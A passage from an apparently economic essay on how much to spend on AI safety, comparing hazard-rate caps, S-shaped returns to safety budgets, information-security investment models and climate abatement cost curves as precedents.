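In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a cap on the hazard rate and a deadline for development. The cap is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. This is close to the 1 percent that the AI Futures Project gives as an example. The deadline again allows each level of capability to arrive at most 12 months late, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. Development can therefore take up to 30 months.

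Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the cap. The company therefore needs S to reach at least ln 57, or 4.05. S grows fastest when all compute goes to safety, at 2.74σ a month, or 0.236 at the fitted σ. At that rate, S reaches 4.05 in 17.2 months, within the 30 available.

If σ is less than 0.57 of the fitted value, even 30 months of this research is not enough, and no policy can keep both promises. A regulator who can't rule out such a low σ shouldn't promise both. The strictest cap that passes this test is also very sensitive to σ, because σ is in an exponent:

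strictest possible cap = 2.82 × e^(−30 × 2.74σ)

At the fitted σ this is 0.0024 a month, but at half that value it is 0.082, about 34 times as high.

Passing the test does not guarantee success, because the company also needs compute to develop its models. Gan therefore works out a policy that passes the test and leaves enough compute for development. For the first year, all compute goes to safety research. By then the company has four times as much compute, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of it and leave the rest for safety research. This policy meets both requirements if σ is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. At that level it leaves an 8 percent risk, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of five years' services. Gan does not establish whether any policy works when σ is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

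With better evidence about σ, the promises can be kept with a smaller loss of services to customers. If the regulator can rule out values of σ below the fitted one, the policy of this kind with the smallest loss spends only 7.5 months on safety research alone, and customers lose 4.1 percent of five years' services.

The shape of the learning curve matters as much as σ. If the half of learning that uses compute had constant returns, moving all compute into safety would multiply learning by 10.5, and the minimum σ would fall from 0.57 to 0.15 times the fitted value. If nine-tenths of learning required no compute, the minimum would rise to 1.16 times the fitted value, and no policy could keep both promises at the fitted σ. The policy also relies on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of that knowledge no longer applied to the final models, the policy would need a σ 1.07 times the fitted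 value.

Gan's two limits on σ, 0.57 and 0.69, stay the same whether the full-speed risk is 75, 25, 10 or 5 percent, but only because the cap shrinks with the risk. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent and the cap stays at 0.0492, the same calculation gives a lower minimum σ, about 0.35 of the fitted value.

The cap alone does little to guarantee survival. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a cumulative hazard of 1.48, which allows a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A cap can also raise the total risk when research is weak. Gan simulates a rule that slows development just enough to stay under the cap and moves the freed compute into safety. If σ is a quarter of its fitted value and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the rule delays development by 52 months and raises the risk to 95 percent, because the hazard rate is lower but lasts much longer.

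Fixed compute shares have the opposite weakness. If the regulator sets capability research at 7.7 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent, the delay is 12 months whatever the value of σ, but the risk depends on σ. With σ at a quarter of its fitted value, these shares lower the risk by 15 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, they raise it by 5 points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level of capability.

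## S-shaped returns: when the best budget is either zero or large

On the curves discussed so far, the first dollar of safety spending removes at least as much risk as any later dollar. On an S-shaped curve, the return on each extra dollar rises before it falls, so the first dollar can be a waste on its own even when a large programme is well worth its cost.

### Why returns might rise before they fall

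Fixed costs can produce this shape. A safety programme may need a secure laboratory, a large block of compute or a team with several specialisms before it gets any results. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) acknowledge that firms often have to buy security in discrete pieces, but they assume that even a very small expense lowers the chance of a breach. They justify this partly by supposing that the firm already has some security staff and equipment that new money adds to. Their assumption about small expenses is harder to defend for a kind of safety work that nobody has started.

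Returns also rise at first when a safeguard works only if it is complete. Suppose protection has ten parts, none of them redundant, so that a failure in any one is enough for a catastrophe, as with a building whose ten doors must all be locked. Each unit of spending per part halves that part's chance of failing. After one unit, each part works half the time, but all ten work together only 0.1 percent of the time. After 3.3 units, each part works 90 percent of the time and the whole system 35 percent. After 6.6 units, each part works 99 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and after ten units, these rise to 99.9 and 99 percent. Most of the protection therefore comes from the spending between the first unit and the last few.

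### The logistic curve

With spending measured as a share s of GDP, the logistic curve is

δ(s) = δ₀(1 + e^(−bm)) / (1 + e^(b(s − m)))

Here m is the midpoint of the S and b sets how steep it is. The factor 1 + e^(−bm) makes the risk equal δ₀ when spending is zero. The marginal return is

−δ′(s) = bδ₀(1 + e^(−bm)) × e^(b(s − m)) / (1 + e^(b(s − m)))²

which peaks at s = m. With b at 50 and m at 10 percent of GDP, the return at the peak is about 38 times the return on the first dollar. Most of the fall in risk, from about 90 percent of its original level to 10 percent, comes between budgets of 5.6 and 14.4 percent.

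### Two solutions to one condition

Take Jones's utility function, −1/c plus a constant, and survival worth about 122 years of consumption. Suppose that all the spending falls in a single year, so s is a share of one year's GDP. Costs and benefits are then both in years of consumption, which avoids the mismatch in Jones's own accounting. With a risk of 1 percent, the first-order condition is

1/(1 − s)² = −122δ′(s)

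At zero spending the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.41, so the first dollar buys 41 cents' worth of survival. But the right side then rises quickly, and the two sides are equal at budgets of 1.9 and 17.4 percent of GDP.

The lower solution is a minimum. Just below 1.9 percent, an extra dollar costs more than the benefit it brings, while just above 1.9 percent the benefit is larger, so moving in either direction is an improvement. The upper solution is a local maximum, which the planner still has to compare with spending nothing. In the table, the cost is s/(1 − s), the utility that people give up, expressed in years of consumption at its original level.

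| Budget, percent of GDP | Risk left, percent | Cost, years | Value of the risk removed, years | Net gain, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.019 | 0.013 | −0.007 |
| 3.4 | 0.97 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.606 | 0.495 |
| 17.4 | 0.025 | 0.210 | 1.190 | 0.980 |
| 25 | 0.001 | 0.333 | 1.219 | 0.886 |

The best budget is therefore 17.4 percent of one year's GDP, or about 1.8 percent a year if society spreads the programme over a decade. Any budget below about 3.4 percent is worse than none. A government that spent 2 percent of GDP on safety as a trial would correctly find that the money had not paid for itself, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that a larger budget would also fail.

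### The tangent-line test

A graph of the value of the risk removed against cost shows whether any positive budget is better than zero. The slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve is the average return at that budget. The steepest such line just touches the curve at the budget with the highest average return, where the average and marginal returns are equal. If the slope of this line is above 1, some positive budget is better than zero; otherwise, none is.

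In the example, the line touches the curve at a budget of 13.1 percent, with a slope of 6.7. A programme of that size returns 6.7 times its cost, although its first dollar returns only 41 cents. The best budget is 17.4 percent, because each dollar between 13.1 and 17.4 percent lowers the average return but still returns more than it costs. On a curve with diminishing returns throughout, the line touches at the origin, so the test is whether the first dollar returns more than it costs.

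The slope is proportional to δ₀, so the risk can fall by a factor of 6.7, to 0.15 percent, before the best budget becomes zero.

| Risk without spending, percent | Return on the first dollar | Best budget, percent of GDP | Risk left, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 | 18.7 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 17.4 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 16.0 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 13.9 | 0.025 |
| 0.16 | 0.07 | 13.3 | 0.026 |
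| 0.14 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.14 |

A budget between zero and 13.1 percent is never optimal, whatever the risk. The best budget barely changes as the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, then drops to zero as the risk falls further. As a result, a society that starts with a risk of 0.14 percent ends up with more than five times the risk of one that starts at 0.16 percent.

The first-dollar test gives the wrong answer for every risk between 0.15 and 2.45 percent. Its result is also almost no guide to the size of the best budget. If the midpoint is 20 percent of GDP instead of 10, the first dollar at a 1 percent risk returns about a third of a cent, yet the best budget is 27 percent of GDP. With that midpoint, the best budget drops to zero when the risk falls to 0.29 percent.

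Near the risk level where the best budget jumps from zero to large, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to welfare as the planner measures it. At a risk of 0.14 percent, spending 12.9 percent of GDP instead of nothing leaves people worse off by less than four days' consumption. A planner who also valued future generations would value survival more, so the jump would come at a lower risk.

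The result depends on how much the programme costs. If the midpoint were 10 percent of GDP in each of ten years, the same gain in survival would cost roughly ten times as much. The best budget would then drop to zero at a risk of 1.5 percent, so it would be zero at a risk of 1 percent.

### What information security has worked out

Economists of computer security usually assume a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average result and so minimises its spending plus its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because risk neutrality is unrealistic for losses that large. Their results about the shape of returns still apply to small safety budgets, where risk aversion matters little.

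Gordon and Loeb use two curves for the chance that an attack succeeds after a firm spends z on extra security. Let v be that chance when z is zero, and L the loss at stake. The first curve, the shifted power law, is v/(αz + 1)^β. The second is v^(αz + 1), which is an exponential in z with a rate of α ln(1/v). On both curves the best budget is zero when the expected loss, vL, is small enough, and it never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of that loss (the 1/e rule). On the first curve the exact limit is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1) of the expected loss, which is 25 percent when β is 1 and approaches 1/e as β grows.

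On the second curve, each dollar removes less and less of the risk as v approaches 1, so the firm protects neither its most vulnerable information nor its safest. With α at 0.00001 and a loss of $400,000, it spends nothing when v is below roughly 0.1 or above roughly 0.7. A zero budget can therefore mean that the danger is severe and protection is too expensive.

Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, showed that for both curves the logarithm of the risk is convex in spending, so each extra dollar removes the same or a smaller fraction of the remaining risk. According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov independently proved that this property is enough for the 1/e rule.

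The proof is short. Let R₀ be the expected loss without spending and R* the expected loss at the best budget z*. At that budget one more dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, so the slope of ln R is −1/R*. A convex curve lies above its tangent, which means that

ln R₀ ≥ ln R* + z*/R*

Writing t for z*/R* and rearranging gives z*/R₀ ≤ te^(−t), and te^(−t) is never more than 1/e.

Lelarge also describes a situation that produces such curves, in which a firm chooses among many independent protections, each of which multiplies the risk by some factor, and buys the best value first. If the firm can also buy fractions of a protection, each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the previous dollar did. A system that needs all its parts violates this condition, because the early parts don't reduce the risk until the later ones are in place.

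The logistic curve has the opposite property everywhere, since each extra dollar removes a larger fraction of the remaining risk. Hausken applied it to information security in 2006. As Willemson, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, gives it, the formula is

v / (1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1))

This is the same curve as the logistic above, with φ in place of b and γ equal to 1/(1 + e^(bm)). (This γ is unrelated to the curvature of utility.) The curve is S-shaped only if γ is below one-half, because otherwise the midpoint is at or below zero spending. With the example's values of b and m, a risk-neutral firm would spend nothing until its expected loss reached a threshold, then jump to spending 85 percent of that loss. The share falls as the loss grows beyond that.

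The 1/e rule can also fail when returns are diminishing. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found counterexamples using the curve v(1 − z/Z)^q, on which spending Z removes all the risk. On this curve, a firm should spend at most ((q − 1)/q)^(q − 1) of its expected loss. This limit is 50 percent when q is 2, and it approaches 100 percent as q approaches 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function has the same form, so the limit is 50 percent for the exponent of 2 in their simulation and just above 37 percent for their calibrated value of 87.

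| Shape of the curve | Best budget as the expected loss grows | Largest share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted power law | Zero, then a smooth rise | 25% if β = 1, at most 37% |
| Exponential | Zero, then a smooth rise | 37% |
| Zero risk at cost Z, diminishing returns | Zero, then a smooth rise toward Z | 50% if q = 2, near 100% as q nears 1 |
| Logistic | Zero, then a jump, then a smooth rise | 85% in the example, near 100% if steeper |
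| Constant or increasing returns up to Z | Zero, then a jump to Z | 100% |

Gordon and Loeb note that a fixed cost F raises the best total budget by F wherever spending is still worthwhile, and widens the range of cases in which the firm should spend nothing. If F is large enough, no spending is worthwhile.

Two decades of work on these formulas have produced little evidence about which one is right. Tanaka and Matsuura compared Gordon and Loeb's two curves using data on email viruses and found that the second fitted better. Willemson calls this support remote, since a curve they did not test might have fitted better than both. Later models, such as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), have mostly kept Gordon and Loeb's convenient assumption that returns diminish from the first dollar.

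### S-shaped curves in models of AI

The most developed use of a logistic curve for AI safety spending is a model of timing. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how fast philanthropic funders should spend their capital when they do not know when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The chance that its arrival goes well is

1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

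where S is preparedness, l sets the steepness and S₀ is the midpoint. (The technical description in the post omits the reciprocal, which would make every probability greater than 1, but a simplified version elsewhere in the post includes it.)

Preparedness combines research with influence over AI developers, and both have strongly diminishing returns to spending. Annual research progress is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling spending increases annual progress by only 23 percent. The exponent for influence is 0.2.

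The model has three levels of difficulty. If AGI arrived immediately, the probability of it going well would be 25 percent in the easy case, 10 percent in the medium case and 4 percent in the hard case. The value of l is 0.2 in the easy case, 0.1 in the medium case and 0.05 in the hard case. With these inputs, the steepest point of the curve is about 5 units of preparedness away in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

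The S-shape affects when the funders spend. With more money, they spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, and with less, they save until they can reach it. If they cannot leave the flat early part this century, Cook and Corlouer recommend a steadier rate. Because saving takes time, the best rate also depends on when AGI is expected. If the median forecast is 2030, the best rate is about 35 percent of capital a year in the hard case and 25 percent in the easy one. If the median is 2040, it is under 10 percent in the hard case and about 18 percent in the easy one.

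Yet the model does not produce a jump to zero, because spending raised to the power 0.3 has an infinite slope at zero, so the first dollar of research in any year is worthwhile. Total funding also has diminishing rather than S-shaped returns, at least over the range that Cook and Corlouer report. Their measure of success is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for delay. It is 0.044 with starting capital of $40 million, 0.092 with $400 million, 0.317 with their estimate of $4 billion, and 0.668 with $40 billion. Each extra billion adds about 0.13 over the first interval, 0.06 over the second and 0.01 over the third. Diminishing returns to research and influence outweigh the steepening part of the logistic curve.

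The inputs are rough. Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, and sometimes no more. When Cook later drew nearly all the parameters at random, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent of capital a year, while actual spending at the time was at most 3 percent.

Few economic models of AI from 2025 or 2026 give safety spending S-shaped returns. On both Jones's curve and Gan's, the marginal return is highest at zero spending. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI and defend it against attack. The best defence per unit of AI deployed is zero when λθ is 1 or less and √(λθ) − 1 above that cutoff, where λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is the capability of the AI. But the budget grows smoothly from zero above the cutoff, exactly as on Gordon and Loeb's first curve with β at 1.

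*The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) provides the closest recent example of a true threshold, a game in which members of a group each decide whether to contribute to a common defence. Unless enough of them contribute, everyone loses what they have left with some fixed probability. The paper mentions the spread of AI as one application, but the game is about cooperation and the value of information, so it doesn't give an optimal safety budget.

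### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The jump in the best budget assumes that the planner knows where the steep part of the curve lies. Cotton-Barratt, in an essay published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a problem that stays unsolved until spending reaches a threshold and is completely solved from then on. If people are unsure even of the threshold's order of magnitude, each doubling of total spending is about equally likely to solve the problem. For a threshold somewhere between x and y, the chance that spending z will be enough is

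ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

An extra dollar raises this chance by 1/(z ln(y/x)), which shrinks as z grows, so expected returns diminish from x onward even though the true curve is a sudden step.

The worked example can also be run with a single spending threshold in place of the logistic curve. Reaching the threshold removes all the risk, but it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent of one year's GDP. At a risk of 1 percent, the best budget is then 13.3 percent of GDP. At 0.1 percent, where the known logistic curve gave zero, it is 1.7 percent. The best budget still drops to zero, but only when the risk falls to about 0.015 percent, and it drops from 0.27 percent of GDP, compared with 13.1 percent under the logistic curve.

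That last budget is about e, or 2.7, times the smallest threshold that the planner thinks possible. Uncertainty therefore removes most of the jump only if a cheap solution is a real possibility. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a project combines a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable part that costs 1,000 units, so no budget below 1,000 can succeed. If everyone agrees that AI safety would cost at least 5 percent of a year's GDP, the smallest budget worth choosing is about 12 percent, nearly as large as on the logistic curve.

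These budgets assume that the planner commits to an amount in advance. A planner who could see whether the problem was solved, and stop at once, should be willing to spend much more if necessary, because each failure rules out the lower thresholds. With the wide range and a 1 percent risk, such a planner would keep spending up to 46 percent of GDP but spend only about 12 percent on average. In AI safety, planners may not be able to do this, since nobody may know whether a safeguard works until it is used on a dangerous system.

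*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that uncertainty also makes any one contribution less likely to decide the outcome. Suppose others have committed 9 percent of GDP. If the threshold is known to be 10 percent, one more percent solves the problem. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 100 percent, the chance that it lies between 9 and 10 percent is only 1.5 percent. finm compares such problems to a proof, where finding 99 of 100 steps is worth far less than finding all 100 unless someone else finds the last one.

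### What small funders can do

A funder whose own budget is far below the threshold should look first at everyone's combined spending. On the logistic curve with a 1 percent risk, spending 1 percent of GDP gives society a return of about half its cost if no one else spends anything. The same contribution returns nearly five times its cost if others already spend 5 percent, and twelve times its cost if they spend 10 percent.

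When total spending is too low, funders can pool their money and make their contributions conditional. In the public goods game in *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), players get their money back if the total misses the threshold. Refunds remove the risk of losing money on a failed effort, although each funder may still hope that the others will pay. They also require a threshold that everyone can identify in advance. Experiments cited in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* found that cooperation depends on whether uncertainty about the threshold is below a critical range. So this uncertainty, which smooths a single planner's expected returns, can make it harder for separate funders to cooperate.

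Funders can also save until they have enough, if the danger is far enough away. A fair lottery offers a chance at a large enough budget without the wait. On the logistic curve, spending 1 percent of GDP directly would remove 0.4 percent of the risk. If funders instead bet that money at fair odds against funders of other causes, for a 1 in 13.5 chance of 13.5 percent of GDP, they would remove 6.3 percent on average, about fifteen times as much. Splitting a budget equally among several risks with S-shaped returns can waste nearly all of it, because each share may be too small to remove much risk.

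Small funders can also pay for work that has no large threshold, such as a cheap study that shows where the steep part of the curve begins, or a design that lets a small team test a safeguard without building a laboratory. Such work can be worthwhile at a budget far too small to lower the risk directly. In the worked example with a risk of 0.2 percent, society gains only 0.05 years of consumption per person from the best programme if the midpoint is 10 percent of GDP, and it should spend nothing if the midpoint is 20 percent. Research that moved the midpoint from 20 to 10 percent would therefore make the programme worth starting.

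## Climate abatement costs and backstop technologies as a precedent

The curves so far show how much risk remains after a given amount of spending. Climate economists usually work in the other direction and estimate what a given cut in emissions would cost. They have done this since about 1990, long enough for other researchers to measure what many kinds of cuts cost in practice. Climate economics is therefore a rare field in which researchers can compare an assumed curve for the cost of prevention with measured costs.

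### The cost of cutting emissions in DICE

DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, is the most widely used economic model of climate change. William Nordhaus developed it, and Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe the 2023 version. If society cuts a fraction μ of its emissions, the cost as a share of world output is

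θ₁μ^θ₂

For 2020, θ₁ is 0.109 and θ₂ is 2.6. Eliminating all emissions that year would have cost 10.9 percent of output. Eliminating half would have cost 1.8 percent (0.109 × 0.5^2.6), so the second half would have cost about five times as much as the first.

The value of θ₁ comes from the price of a backstop technology, a substitute for fossil fuels that is available in unlimited quantity at a fixed high price. Write σ for the tons of emissions that come with each dollar of output when nobody controls them. Cutting a further small fraction dμ removes σdμ tons per dollar of output and costs θ₁θ₂μ^(θ₂ − 1)dμ, so the last ton costs θ₁θ₂μ^(θ₂ − 1)/σ. When μ is 1, this must equal the backstop price p, which gives

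θ₁ = pσ/θ₂

At any lower level of control, the last ton costs pμ^(θ₂ − 1).

In the journal version of the paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) set the price p at $515 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2050, the median in a comparison of detailed energy models. They assume the price falls by 1 percent a year from nearly $700 in 2020 until 2050, and by 0.1 percent a year afterwards. The cost of eliminating all emissions falls much further, to 2.7 percent of output in 2100, mostly because emissions per dollar of output decline.

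The formula also gives the best cut in emissions for any estimate of the damage per ton. The Obama administration estimated that damage at about $46 for 2017. On the 2020 curve, that estimate would justify cutting about 18 percent of emissions, at a cost of 0.13 percent of output.

### Where the backstop came from

The backstop was originally a way to price oil. In *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, Nordhaus (1973) asked whether markets were using up cheap fuels too fast. In a simplified example, a limited stock of oil that is free to extract can generate electricity for T years, after which nuclear power can generate it forever at a price p. Oil owners can sell now or wait, so today's price must be p discounted over T years, or pe^(−rT) at an interest rate r.

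If a society depends on a limited fuel and has no backstop to replace it, no plan meets demand forever, and the model's energy prices become infinite. Even a very expensive backstop solves this problem, provided that it meets the demand and has a practically unlimited resource base.

But a distant backstop has little effect on today's price. At the 10 percent interest rate that Nordhaus used, a backstop 50 years away implies a price today of less than 1 percent of the backstop's price. When Nordhaus assumed that every speculative or still-developing technology was a hundred times more expensive, the price of refined petroleum rose by less than 10 percent.

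Nordhaus expected the backstop to be breeder reactors, which would begin replacing other energy sources around 2020 and supply the whole economy by 2120. His model left out solar power because solar equipment had a capital cost perhaps a hundred times that of conventional equipment.

### From cost curve to risk curve

To compare the DICE curve with the others, set spending s equal to θ₁μ^θ₂ and solve for μ. The share of harm that remains after spending a share s of output is

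1 − (s/θ₁)^(1/θ₂)

up to s = θ₁, and zero from there on. The table compares this with an exponential curve that also removes half the harm for 1.8 percent of output.

| Share of output spent | Harm removed, DICE curve | Harm removed, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 40% | 32% |
| 1.8% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 74% | 85% |
| 10.9% | 100% | 98.5% |

The curves differ most at the two ends. On the DICE curve, the marginal return at zero spending is infinite because s is raised to the power 1/2.6, or about 0.38, so some spending is always optimal, as on a power law. At the other end, a finite budget removes all the harm, and the last dollar still removes 38 percent as much as the average dollar. A planner who cares enough about the harm will eliminate it entirely, which never happens on an exponential curve.

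Suppose a risk-neutral planner faces an expected loss L, as a share of output, and minimises the sum of spending and the remaining loss. The optimal budget is μ/θ₂ times L, where μ is the share of the loss it removes. For a loss of 1 percent of output, the planner spends 0.05 percent of output and removes 12 percent of the loss. For a loss of 10 percent, the planner spends 2 percent and removes 52 percent of the loss. Once the loss reaches 28 percent, the planner spends the full 10.9 percent. At that threshold, the budget is 38 percent of the loss, slightly above the limit in Gordon and Loeb's rule.

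If the same curve described a recurring hazard, society could survive indefinitely only by spending the full 10.9 percent of output every year. Spending 10 percent would leave 3.3 percent of the hazard. With a starting hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival would then fall to one half after about 21,000 years.

Both properties follow from the choice of formula. The first return is infinite only if the first ton costs nothing to abate. If it cost $10, a planner who valued avoiding a ton at less than $10 would not abate. The upper end depends on θ₁, which modellers sometimes change for convenience. *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (2025) keeps θ₂ at 2.6 but deliberately sets θ₁ high enough, at 0.7, that eliminating all emissions is never optimal.

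Some modellers do test the shape of the cost curve against data. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* fits its curve to a commercial dataset that gives the emissions cuts in each region at several carbon prices between 2025 and 2040. It compares formulas by goodness of fit and uses one in which the cost of the last ton is aμ + bμ⁴. This formula also starts at zero, which makes the return on the first dollar infinite. But the data are projections rather than observed costs, so a good fit shows only that the formula agrees with another forecast.

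### How the assumed costs compare with real ones

A marginal abatement cost curve ranks ways to cut emissions from cheapest to most expensive and shows how many tons each could cut. The best-known curve, published by the consulting firm McKinsey in 2009, uses engineering estimates. It starts with many options with negative costs, such as better insulation, which would cut emissions and save money.

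Economists tend to doubt such estimates, since people would presumably have taken up free savings already. *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Gillingham and Stock, 2018) compares the costs of actual and proposed policies, using more than 50 economics articles. A selection of these costs shows their wide range.

| Policy | Cost per ton of carbon dioxide or equivalent, 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
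| Nudges to save energy | −190 |
| Reforestation | 1 to 10 |
| Clean Power Plan (proposed limits on US power plants) | 11 |
| Wind energy subsidies | 2 to 260 |
| Home insulation assistance | 350 |
| Battery electric car subsidies | 350 to 640 |
| Solar panel subsidies | 140 to 2,100 |
| Low-carbon fuel standard | 100 to 2,900 |

Home insulation is the clearest failure of the engineering estimates. They often give it a negative cost, but a randomised trial found that it cost more than it saved, which works out at $350 per ton. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, policies almost always cost more in practice than McKinsey's curve implied. Some measures do save money. Letters comparing a household's energy use with that of its neighbours cost very little and save more than they cost, but the total cut is small and may not last.

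The range is also a problem for the DICE curve, which assumes that society buys the cheapest cuts first. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that current policy cuts emissions by about 5 percent, and on their curve the last ton of those cuts should cost around $6. Most of the policies Gillingham and Stock reviewed cost more than $46 per ton, and the most expensive cost about four times DICE's 2020 price for eliminating the last ton of emissions. A hazard function for AI makes the same assumption when it treats safety spending as a single number, so it gives what the money could achieve if people spent it well.

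Costs also changed much faster than they would on a smooth schedule. Gillingham and Stock report that the price of solar panels fell by two-thirds between 2010 and 2015, and the price of electric car batteries by three-quarters between 2009 and 2015. Both prices fell about 20 percent a year, while DICE's backstop price falls 1 percent a year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the backstop price is the cost of eliminating the hardest emissions, and solar panels mostly eliminate easier ones. Still, by 2018, replacing coal power with large solar plants cost an estimated $28 per ton. Over the same decades, the cost of building nuclear plants rose, although anyone relying on the 1973 list of technologies would have expected the opposite.

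Spending caused much of the fall in solar prices. Germany paid very high prices for rooftop solar power, and the estimated cost of the German and Spanish schemes ranges from about $570 to $1,490 per ton of emissions avoided. These purchases helped manufacturers build larger factories and gave them a reason to innovate, which made panels cheaper worldwide. Gillingham and Stock therefore distinguish a policy's static cost, which counts only the emissions it avoids directly, from its dynamic cost, which also accounts for its effect on later prices.

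The DICE formula covers only static costs. The energy economist Michael Grubb and co-authors have criticised the model for leaving out induced innovation (the effect of today's spending on future costs) and inertia (the extra cost of changing quickly when power stations and buildings last for decades). The backstop price follows a fixed timetable regardless of what society spends. The planner also knows that timetable in advance, a simplification that *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* acknowledges in its own use of the model. The cost formula depends only on the current year's μ, so by itself it assigns the same cost to a given μ whether society reached it suddenly or gradually.

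These omissions can reverse the choice of where to start. If society will eventually eliminate all emissions, lowering the backstop price by 1 percent saves 0.027 percent of output a year at the 2100 cost level. A programme that achieved this for a single payment of 0.1 percent of output would pay for itself in about four years, even if it cut no emissions directly. Inertia can also favour starting with expensive, long-lived investments, because they replace polluting ones that would otherwise last for decades. An AI safety budget based on a fixed hazard function would leave out both effects.

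### Climate models with a risk of catastrophe

DICE treats climate damage as a smooth loss of output. Other climate models are closer to the AI case because in them pollution raises the hazard rate of a sudden, irreversible collapse. Spending reduces this hazard indirectly, by lowering emissions and therefore the stock of greenhouse gas that determines it.

Theorists have often assumed very little about how the hazard of catastrophe depends on the stock of pollution. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, require only that the hazard never falls as pollution rises, because they want qualitative results. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, assume that the hazard is zero when people have added no greenhouse gas, and that each extra unit raises it by at least some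 minimum amount.

In Tsur and Zemel's model, clean energy is available at a constant price, so it acts as a backstop. Replacing all fossil fuel with it costs a limited amount, however large the economy becomes, while the loss from a catastrophe keeps growing. At some finite date, it therefore becomes worthwhile to stop emissions entirely. The stock of past emissions then decays, and the hazard of catastrophe falls toward zero.

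The best tax on emissions rises at γ times the growth rate, where γ is the curvature of utility (Tsur and Zemel write η). With growth of 2 percent and γ of 1.5, the tax doubles about every 23 years. If today's tax were a tenth of the level that drives out fossil fuel, it would reach that level in 77 years. Without a tax, emissions rise to their maximum and stay there, because no single household's choices noticeably affect the hazard.

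Because the hazard depends on the stock of greenhouse gas, it continues after emissions stop. Suppose it is 0.1 percent a year when emissions stop and then falls by 0.5 percent a year as the gas decays. The cumulative hazard from then on is 0.2, which leaves an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. This depends on the assumption that a world with no added greenhouse gas has no hazard. Tsur and Zemel also say that their result surely depends partly on their assumptions that the price of clean energy is constant and that policy does not affect growth.

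A model needs a specific hazard function to produce numerical results. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013) use a small constant for natural events plus a pollution term that rises as a power of the extra greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. They choose a low and a high version for illustration, with the pollution term 100 times as large in the high version. In the low version, doubling the extra gas raises the pollution term more than tenfold, so halving the gas would cut the term by more than nine-tenths. If the term were linear, halving the gas would cut it by half.

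A small change of formula can greatly distort abatement costs, as it does in Bommier and colleagues' model. They take an exponent of 2.7 from an earlier version of DICE but apply it to the share of output that people keep, so emissions are proportional to (1 − s)^2.7, the same form as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard rate. Giving up 1 percent of output then cuts emissions by 2.7 percent, compared with 40 percent on the DICE-2023 curve, and halving emissions costs 23 percent of output instead of 1.8 percent.

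The first dollar now has a finite return, so the optimal budget can be zero. With the low hazard and ordinary discounting, Bommier and colleagues find that the planner never pays for cleaner technology. On the DICE curve, the same planner would spend something when facing the same hazard.

Researchers usually substitute expert judgment for data on the hazard. *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) assumes that the hazard rate of a climate tipping point rises in proportion to warming since 2000. It infers the size of that effect from published assessments of the chance of tipping by 2100, and gets between 0.27 and 0.46 percent a year for each degree, depending on the amount of warming. The assumption fits the assessments only roughly, because they would all give the same rate if the hazard were proportional to warming.

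The slope of the hazard matters more for policy than its level. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's *Climate Tipping and Economic Growth*, the part of the carbon price that reflects the effect of emissions on the chance of catastrophe is proportional to the marginal hazard, which is the increase in hazard from a little more warming. Two hazard functions can therefore give the same risk today but imply very different carbon prices. The paper's planner also saves more to reduce the harm if the catastrophe comes, but saving would not help against extinction.

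### What carries over to AI

Economists can draw an abatement curve because emissions cuts from different sources can be added together. A ton of emissions avoided by a wind farm is worth the same as a ton avoided by insulation, and the two cuts are mostly independent. Researchers can therefore measure each option separately, and sorting the options by cost per ton guarantees diminishing returns.

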